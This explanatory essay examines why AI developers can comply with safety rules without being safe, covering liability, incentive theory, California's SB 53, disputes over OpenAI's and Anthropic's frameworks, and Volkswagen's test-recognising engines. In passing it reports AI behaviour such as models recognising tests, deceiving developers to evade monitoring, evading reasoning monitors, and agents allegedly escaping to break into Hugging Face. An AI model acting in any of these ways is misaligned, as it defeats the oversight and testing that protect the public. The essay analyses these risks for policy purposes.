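# Incentives for AI developers to make systems safe rather than only compliant

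## Why a developer can comply without being safe

AI developers face a growing number of safety requirements. Laws and contracts may make them test a system before release, publish a safety policy or let an outsider inspect their work, and some developers do these things voluntarily. But meeting a requirement does not always make a system safer, and it often costs less to comply without improving safety. Several policies are meant to make safety more profitable than compliance alone, including liability for harm, compulsory insurance, independent audits and rewards for employees who report wrongdoing. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

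Suppose a regulator publishes a list of 500 requests for help making a weapon, and requires every chatbot to refuse at least 99 percent of them. One developer spends months retraining its model to recognise dangerous requests however users phrase them. A competitor writes a filter that blocks any request on the list. Both chatbots pass, but anyone who rewords a listed request can still get the answer from the competitor's.

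The competitor has achieved surface compliance, which means it has met the letter of a requirement, or scored well on the requirement's measure, without reducing the risk behind it. It has broken no rule, and its managers may sincerely think they have done their part. A model that recognises when someone is testing it can also lead to surface compliance, even if nobody intends it.

### Why a developer's own motives fall short

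Developers do have reasons of their own to care about safety, since customers leave products that fail them. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points to Volvo, which let its competitors use the three-point seat belt in 1959 and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. He also recalls that Ford had tried to sell safety three years earlier, with seat belts at a $9 surcharge, and gained no competitive edge from it. The market's reward for safety is real but unreliable, and it probably works best when the person at risk is also the person paying. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar view from the economics literature: market pressure does a good deal to prevent small accidents and accidents to a product's own users, and much less to prevent catastrophes that hit outsiders. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he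 has a stake in the subject.)

Harm to outsiders is an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats this as the core problem of frontier AI. If a model helps a terrorist group build a biological weapon, the developer bears almost none of the loss. The textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates the risk, as a government can do for climate change by taxing each ton of carbon dioxide. But no one can measure how much risk a particular training run adds, so Weil would rather make developers pay for harm once it happens.

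Competition weakens the motive further. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that one company's careless practices can spread because rivals lose ground by being careful. Trout adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to rivals, who can copy the results. Delay also weakens the motive, because a developer that skips a month of testing gains the month immediately, while the harm may take years to appear and a lawsuit over it may take years more.

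The spending figures fit this account. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) puts AI companies' investment in making systems powerful at tens to hundreds of times their investment in making them safe. That ratio must depend heavily on what counts as safety work, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude. OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its safety team but, according to Arbel, left the team with 1 to 2 percent.

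### Four kinds of rule

If a developer's own motives for safety are not enough, the law can add to them in four ways, though each leaves room for superficial compliance. A rule can require everyone to take a specific precaution. A management-based rule requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks, without specifying the method or the result. A performance-based rule requires a measured result and leaves the method to the firm. Liability makes the firm pay for harm afterwards, without prescribing anything in advance.

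| Kind of rule | AI example | How a developer can satisfy it on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed means | Keep the files that make up a trained model on encrypted servers | Encrypt the servers and give hundreds of employees the key |
| Management-based | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, an account of the severe risks the developer will test for and its response to each level of risk | Write a framework vague enough to permit whatever the company planned to do anyway |
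| Performance-based | Refuse 99 percent of the harmful prompts in a test | Block the prompts on the list |
| Liability after harm | Compensate the owners of computers damaged by a worm that a model wrote | Leave too little evidence for victims to prove the cause, or hold too few assets to pay them |

The choice between prescriptive rules, management-based rules, performance-based rules and liability depends largely on who has the relevant knowledge. A regulator can prescribe methods only if it knows which ones work, and nobody knows this well for frontier AI. Management-based rules use the developer's own knowledge, but they also let the developer set its own standard. Performance-based rules need a metric that tracks the risk. Liability requires no such knowledge in advance, and of the four it comes closest to tying the developer's payoff to harm itself. How close it comes depends on the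 standard the courts apply and how much the developer can pay.

### Negligence, strict liability and the firm that cannot pay

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has two main standards. Under negligence, a developer pays only if the victim proves that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's essay in *Noema*, gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation however good the cage was. US courts reserve this kind of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Van der Merwe and colleagues say frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but note that judges seldom add new activities to the list.

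A developer that is liable only for negligence has reason to take the precautions a court would expect, but little reason to go beyond them. Weil argues that negligence liability, like prescriptive regulation, therefore helps spread established practices but does little to produce new ones, which is a serious weakness when no one yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. Under strict liability, every reduction in expected harm saves the developer money, even if it comes from a precaution that no regulator or judge has thought of.

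In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan makes a qualified case for negligence as the main basis of liability for these models. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat regulatory compliance as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer that complies can still lose in court if it ignored precautions that the rest of the industry takes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, because US courts look to reasonable practice when deciding what is negligent. These arguments seem right as far as they go. Negligence can bring developers from compliance up to good industry practice, but it does much less to make systems safe where that practice falls short, which is the problem Weil's argument concerns.

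Both standards have a practical weakness in that someone has to connect the harm to the developer. If a criminal uses a model to steal a person's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Some harms, such as damage to an election, do not fit the categories of personal injury or property damage.

Both also fail when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Such a firm is called judgment-proof, and the damages it cannot pay do not deter it. If a developer with $50 billion in assets has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and a purely self-interested firm would not spend more than that to remove the risk entirely. Even perfectly enforced strict liability would therefore provide only a twentieth of the right incentive.

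Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude from limits like this one that regulation should lead and tort law should fill the gaps. Weil accepts that existing doctrine falls short for very large harms but thinks legislators can repair it. They could allow extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse, and require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. The disagreement depends partly on whether such smaller accidents will happen before a very large one. Weil concedes that his version of liability works badly if they are rare.

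### Several tasks, one measure

Suppose instead that regulators do lead, and that they reward developers for results on a test. The standard analysis of what follows is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). It covers an agent (a worker or contractor) who does several tasks for a principal (the person paying), when the principal can measure only some of the tasks. Its leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. A footnote describes a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989, which is close to what the developer with the prompt filter did.

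In the simplest version of the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour of work is equally burdensome on either. The contract pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. The agent will work on both tasks only if another hour earns the same on each. Since the unmeasured task earns no bonus, any bonus on the measured task leads the agent to spend every hour on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner hiring a builder, who can see whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's attention to detail. They prove in their first proposition that if the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even when the builder does not mind risk.

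The result depends on the assumption that the builder is willing to do a certain amount of decent work without a bonus, and to divide it as the homeowner asks. A builder who worked only for bonuses would do nothing for a flat fee.

It also depends on the tasks competing for effort. In a more general version, when measurement of the first task is free of error, the best bonus is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

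Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is the rate at which extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly to the agent, and C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of the other. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than the measured task alone would justify, possibly even negative. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. The effect of a test therefore depends on its design. A test that changes every time, and that a developer can pass only by building general tools for finding failures, may well make the rest of its safety work easier, whereas a fixed public list of prompts makes that work harder.

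In an invented example, a developer has 100 staff hours to spend. Each hour spent raising its test score earns it 3 units. Each hour spent on robustness, meaning safe behaviour under conditions the test does not cover, earns it 1 unit and saves the public 10. The developer therefore puts all 100 hours into the score, earning 300 units and saving the public nothing. Spending those hours on robustness would have earned it 100 units and saved the public 1,000.

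A regulator who sees little improvement in safety may increase the reward for the score. Suppose one large customer cares about robustness and pays the firm 4 an hour for up to 30 hours of work on it. While the reward for the score is 3 an hour, the firm spends those 30 hours on robustness, which saves the public 300. If the regulator raises the reward to 6, the firm moves those hours to the score too, and the public saves nothing.

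The larger reward also makes other remedies harder. Suppose, leaving the customer aside, that courts make the firm pay a share of the harm that robustness work would have prevented. When the score is worth 3, the firm switches to robustness once that share exceeds 20 percent, because 1 plus a fifth of 10 equals 3. When the score is worth 6, the share must exceed 50 percent.

Holmstrom and Milgrom would weaken the reward for the measured task, or give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A company can do the second, for instance by setting up a safety team with its own budget and no targets for test scores. Both are harder for a government regulating a company. A government cannot put a developer on a flat fee, because customers and investors will keep paying for capability whatever the regulator does. Separating the tasks is harder because the company's managers set the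 safety team's budget.

### When breaking the rule pays

Everything so far assumes that the developer obeys. It may also cheat, and here the calculation is shorter. A violation pays when

gain > penalty × chance of detection

If skipping a required test saves a developer $20 million, the fine is $100 million and the regulator catches one violator in ten, the expected penalty is $10 million and the developer profits by skipping the test. The regulator can deter this by catching more than one violator in five or by raising the fine above $200 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the prospect of paying damages in private lawsuits on top of fines adds to the expected cost of noncompliance, which is most useful where regulators struggle to detect violations.

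The chance of detecting a violation by an AI developer may be low. *Catastrophic Liability* describes developers' safety claims as difficult or impossible for outside policymakers and researchers to check, because the work is so opaque. Larger fines can make up for this only up to a point, since a penalty larger than the company's assets deters no more than one equal to them. Larger fines also give the developer with the prompt filter no reason to change, because it has not committed a violation.

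### A tax cut for research in China

A Chinese tax program provides evidence from outside AI on how companies behave when money depends on a number they report themselves. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines the program, InnoCom, which gives a lower tax rate to firms whose spending on research and development (R&D) passes a set share of their sales. Before 2008 the threshold was 5 percent, and a firm that qualified could pay 15 percent tax instead of 33. A reform in 2008 cut the ordinary rate to 25 percent and set new thresholds of 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium firms and 3 percent for large ones. The study uses tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

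Firms clustered just above the threshold that applied to them, small firms only at 6 percent and large firms at 3 percent. Large foreign-owned firms already had low taxes before the reform and did not cluster then. After the reform ended that privilege, they also clustered at 3 percent. It is hard to explain this pattern without the tax cut.

Some of the extra R&D was existing spending that firms had relabelled. Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, alongside office equipment and business travel. At each threshold, other administrative expenses dropped abruptly. For large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to the large firms' data and estimate that relabelled spending made up 24.2 percent of the R&D that participating firms reported. The share ranged from 4.3 percent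 at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth, and firms with the poorest research opportunities relabelled most.

The 24.2 percent figure is a model estimate, and nobody audited the invoices behind it. Part of the drop in other expenses could reflect a real shift of resources or more careful bookkeeping. When the researchers reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, their other estimates barely changed.

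The program also increased real research spending, by 16.4 percent at the median participating firm. The researchers calculate that the program was worth its cost if research by one firm helps others even moderately. But their simulations support the worry about stronger rewards, because a larger tax cut produced both more real research and a larger relabelled share. With the threshold at 6 percent, lowering the special tax rate from 21 percent to 10 percent raised that share by almost 10 percentage points.

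### Tax credits for AI safety

Some scholars want to use tax incentives to promote AI safety. In a 2025 draft, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), Eyal-Cohen (then writing as Eyal) and Arbel complained that spending on AI safety amounted to small budgets and "safety-washing". In their published article, they propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety. A tax credit suits a government that does not want to slow its own companies down, because it makes safety research profitable without making anything else unprofitable.

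Arbel says the most serious objection to a safety subsidy is that safety research is hard to tell apart from ordinary capability research. He answers that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense, especially given the risk to their reputations. He and Eyal-Cohen also propose attestation and audits.

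The Chinese evidence suggests that this answers only part of the objection. Firms relabelled expenses simply by moving them from one line of their accounts to another, and an AI developer could likewise claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, without redirecting any money. The categories are also harder to tell apart in AI than they were in the Chinese accounts. Arbel himself reports that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer could honestly describe much of its ordinary work as safety research.

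The design of the credit would matter. Chen and colleagues simulated an ordinary American-style credit, open to every firm that does research. Without relabelling, it cost far less than the Chinese program for the same amount of real research. With relabelling at the level they had estimated for China, it cost more, and they expect relabelling to be easier under such a credit because the tax authority must audit so many claimants. Limiting the credit to a handful of frontier developers would avoid much of this problem. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a different condition, that each participating company publish and maintain a policy covering listed topics such as risk assessment, security protocols and human oversight. This is a management-based rule tied to a tax credit, and a company could meet it with a well-written document.

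### Four questions to put to a policy

Any policy that sets out to make safety pay has to survive four questions.

1. **Does the developer's payoff depend on harm, or on a stand-in for harm?** Liability aims at harm itself. A test score, a published framework and a research budget are all stand-ins, and a developer can improve each of them while the risk stays where it was.
2. **Who does the measuring, and who pays them?** Chinese firms classified their own expenses. An outside auditor is an improvement only if the auditor does not lose business by reporting bad news.
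3. **Can the developer shift effort to the part that someone measures?** If it can, a stronger reward may leave the public worse off, as it did with the 30 hours of robustness work.
4. **Could the developer pay for the worst outcome?** Where it could not, even a perfectly enforced duty to compensate victims leaves part of the risk with the public, and something else has to supply the missing incentive before the accident happens.

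## California's SB 53: developers bound by safety frameworks they write themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a management-based rule for frontier developers. It became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, but they decide most of what goes into it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

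### What the law requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

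The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate AI-run frauds of $2 million each would therefore fall outside the definition, although together they would cost $2 billion.

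A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds, name any tests or specify how much outside assessment is enough. The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

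With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put these in the system card, the technical report developers usually release with a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger or a breach.

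Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If they find that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
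- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This list would leave out most near misses. The first category does not apply if a criminal gang steals a model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone. The third does not apply to an escaped model that damages only computers. The fourth could cover near misses, but only those that involve deception. The law's employee protections use a wider definition, which counts stolen weights if they lead to property damage.

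A large developer that breaks these rules, or departs from its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The smallest company subject to it, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The law has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that omits the same assessment from three releases has committed one violation or three.

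### Why a precise promise is risky

Suppose one developer's framework promises that two outside laboratories will test every new model for at least four weeks, and that the developer will not release a model if either laboratory finds that it helps a beginner make a biological weapon. A second developer's framework promises to consult outside experts where appropriate and to weigh all the evidence before release. Later a rival announces a launch date, and both companies cut outside testing to two weeks. Only the first has broken the law, because only its framework set a minimum testing period.

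The first company's lawyers could have predicted this. The precise promise gave the company no legal benefit when it wrote the framework, and exposed it to a possible breach. The lawyers would naturally advise replacing "four weeks" with "sufficient time" at the next annual review. The company can do this openly, as long as it publishes a justification.

The penalty also does more to discourage companies from making precise promises than to make them keep those promises. If releasing a model two weeks early is worth $30 million, a certain fine of $1 million will not stop the company. But when the company is choosing between two wordings for its framework and neither would earn it more money, it may well pick the one that cannot lead to a fine. The small penalty can therefore make the framework vaguer without making the release any safer. A larger penalty would make the company more likely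 to keep a precise promise, but would also give it more reason to avoid making one.

There are limits to how vague a company can make its framework. The framework has to describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, so the Attorney General could argue that a document with no thresholds does not comply. A company can also choose flexible wording in good faith. A test named in January may be too easy for its models by June, and a framework that required that test would take up time its safety staff could spend on a better one.

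### What publication adds

Publishing the framework gives other people a reason to care whether the company follows it. If the framework promises four weeks of outside testing, an employee who knows the testing lasted two can see that the company broke its promise. Business customers can write the framework into their contracts, and investors can complain that the company misled them if it doesn't follow the framework. Published frameworks may also matter in negligence cases, where courts look at industry practice, because they make it easier to show which precautions are common. A plaintiff could also cite the developer's own framework as evidence of what it thought reasonable.

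Publishing a framework is most useful when its promises are precise, because an employee cannot easily show that a company failed to do what was "appropriate". But the law's penalty discourages precise promises, so its two effects work against each other. There is some early evidence about which effect is stronger.

### Promises before the law

Before SB 53, developers' commitments were mostly voluntary. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a set of safety commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 against a detailed rubric, based on what each company had publicly disclosed.

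The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 66 percent. The other ten companies scored 60 percent or less, averaging 40.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the first signatories did better because the commitments fitted their existing business better. They thought extra time to publish documents was a less likely explanation, because both of the 2023 groups had had over 15 months.

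These scores measure disclosure, which is a stand-in for safety. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security without disclosing it. The Frontier Model Forum had also published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so its members may have been better at both doing the work and documenting it. Still, the scores show how uneven voluntary disclosure was. California's legislature cited this problem as a reason for SB 53, finding that some developers' reports were not consistent or sufficient.

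### OpenAI's two frameworks

The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without required safeguards. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for extra safeguards at that risk level to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. OpenAI's safety report for the model had said that these safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy, but also called the policy's wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

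Whoever was right about the policy, the dispute shows how ambiguity can help a developer. If OpenAI had written plainly that every high-risk cyber model needed the safeguards, it could not have relied on a second reading. Publishing the policy was also valuable, because it let a small nonprofit compare the policy with the release and make the company respond.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53. In it, OpenAI describes the framework as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The older Preparedness Framework stayed in force, and OpenAI says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

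The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk except manipulation, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability, some in considerable detail. At the second tier for loss of control, for example, a model can reliably evade a variety of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises to use the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment".

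A company that wanted to limit its legal exposure would be expected to do roughly this, keeping its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and putting hedged ones in the legally enforceable document. OpenAI gives a more innocent explanation, which is that the legal framework has to use definitions from California and the European Union, including thresholds for computing power, while the older policy can use OpenAI's own. The order of events fits either explanation.

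In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026, despite its hedged framework. According to Forlini, OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied.

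The wording of the new framework gives OpenAI a partial defence, because a promise to use tiers where practicable is not obviously a promise to publish one for every model. The bigger problem for OpenAI is that it states elsewhere, without that qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made those estimates for the three releases as part of its risk assessments under the framework, SB 53 required it to publish summaries of them. If it did not make them, it has to explain why it said it does. OpenAI could still answer that its system cards cover the relevant tests under other headings, and no court has ruled on the point.

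If the Midas Project is right and each release counts as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. That may help explain why the company has become more supportive of the law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

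### A lawsuit under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, both much older than any AI statute, rather than seeking SB 53's penalty. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on breaches of other laws.

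The lawsuit depends on comparing OpenAI's public statements with its conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, even as it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. SB 53 was written to expose similar failures.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It would take 400 violations at that rate to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, so the court orders are probably the greater threat. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI told CBS News that the state was singling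 it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

The complaint also points to a weakness in SB 53, which gives the state no power to inspect a developer and requires no outside audit. The state mostly learns what the developer chooses to assess and report, unless an employee comes forward or a victim notices the harm. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

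### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

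Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would do little good if others carried on, because less careful companies would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The argument is serious, but any developer could make it at any time, and a pledge that lapses whenever competition is close gives the least protection when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The new version added regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of planned safety work, so outsiders may learn more about what Anthropic does even though it has promised less.

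The change came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is not evidence that the law caused it. Anthropic had already put its SB 53 commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and called the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The competitive argument is enough to explain the change. SB 53 would not have prevented it either, because even if the pledge had been in the binding framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days.

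### New York, Europe and the White House

Other governments have made different choices about how much to leave to the developer and who should check the result.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who checks? | What can a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The developer reports on itself, and the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
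| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act are binding | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | No | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

New York's law follows California's closely. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The law also creates a state office with staff to monitor these companies, which may matter more than its higher penalty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats a comparison of the two laws as a guide to where US policy is heading, though New York's has no record to judge yet.

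The EU Code requires more. A company that signs the safety chapter has to give the Commission its full framework and a report on each model explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Companies' promises may also be less vague under this arrangement, because they can be precise with the regulator without giving the same text to potential plaintiffs. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its European framework, so the Commission should see much more than the public does.

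Signatories to the Code also agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists signs of this, such as managers setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and giving the people who assess risks enough independence to reach an unbiased view. Staff should also be able to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys should show that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Giving risk assessors independence comes close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of assigning measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. These commitments are hard to enforce, because a company can write a pay policy that mentions safety and still promote the people who ship products fastest, and a regulator in Brussels would struggle to tell.

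The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It has no legal force. It will probably have its main effect through publicity, as with the 2023 commitments, and through any later law that adopts the same standards.

### What planning laws did for factories

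These frameworks are too new for anyone to measure whether they reduce harm. The closest evidence comes from factories. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied 14 US states that required plants to plan how they would cut their use or release of toxic chemicals. Managers had to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures. The states generally did not require them to carry out the plans, so these laws, as written, were weaker than SB 53.

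Bennear used records from about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. Because the states adopted the laws at different times, she could separate their effect from national trends. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. But the effect lasted only about six years. A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found strong evidence that state pollution-prevention programs could affect releases.

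This is better than a sceptic would predict. Just requiring managers to look for improvements seems to have led them to find some. The effect may have faded because plants had used up the cheap improvements, which would mean the laws had worked, or because the plans had turned into routine paperwork. Plants also reported their own releases, so part of the decline in reported releases could reflect changes in how they estimated them.

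A developer that has to write down how it would respond to stolen weights may notice that it has no good answer and fix the problem before anyone requires it to. New models also bring new risks, so cheap improvements may take longer to run out than they did in factories. But a plant that wastes less solvent saves its own money, while the money a developer saves by making a catastrophe less likely is mostly other people's. The states could also track each plant's releases in pounds from year to year, whereas California has no comparable figure for the risk from an AI model.

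## Volkswagen's diesel engines: products that recognise the test

A measured result can mislead as badly as a vague framework if the product behaves differently during the test. The US limit on car emissions was a precise, performance-based rule. From the 2009 to the 2016 model year, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the US that met the limit only in the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) laboratory test. On ordinary roads, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

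### How the engine recognised the laboratory

A carmaker tests emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while standing still. The test follows a published drive cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds. Using the same sequence for every car makes the results comparable, but it also lets a computer in the car recognise the sequence.

Volkswagen's engine software recognised when a car was being tested, as the company admitted in the statement of facts it agreed with the Justice Department when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The software ran the exhaust controls at full strength if the driving matched a standard test, and otherwise switched to a mode that cut them back sharply. Under US law, software like this is called a defeat device.

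The managers responsible realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel that met the new NOx limit and also attracted enough American buyers. The larger 3.0-litre engines, made by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, cleaned their exhaust by injecting a solution of urea. Audi cheated by injecting less of it on the road than in tests, so it could fit a smaller tank that left more trunk space, and owners could drive further between services. Buyers could notice these benefits but had no way of noticing the extra NOx.

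The detector made mistakes, too. In 2012 parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, because nobody turns it on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told them it was an improvement.

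Staff objected several times. One engineer warned colleagues in 2006 that the function was pure "cycle-beating", and others took their objections to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and not get caught. Carmakers already had to describe and justify any software that altered the emissions controls, but this requirement didn't stop Volkswagen because the company was willing to lie.

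### A $69,000 road test

The EPA's routine checks had found nothing wrong. The discovery came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, which hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. According to slides from the university's engine centre, CAFEE (2019), the award for the work was about $69,000, and luck played a major part in what followed.

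*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) does not name the cars, but the slides identify them.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 grams per km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 grams per km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
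| BMW X5 | Not tested there | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills |

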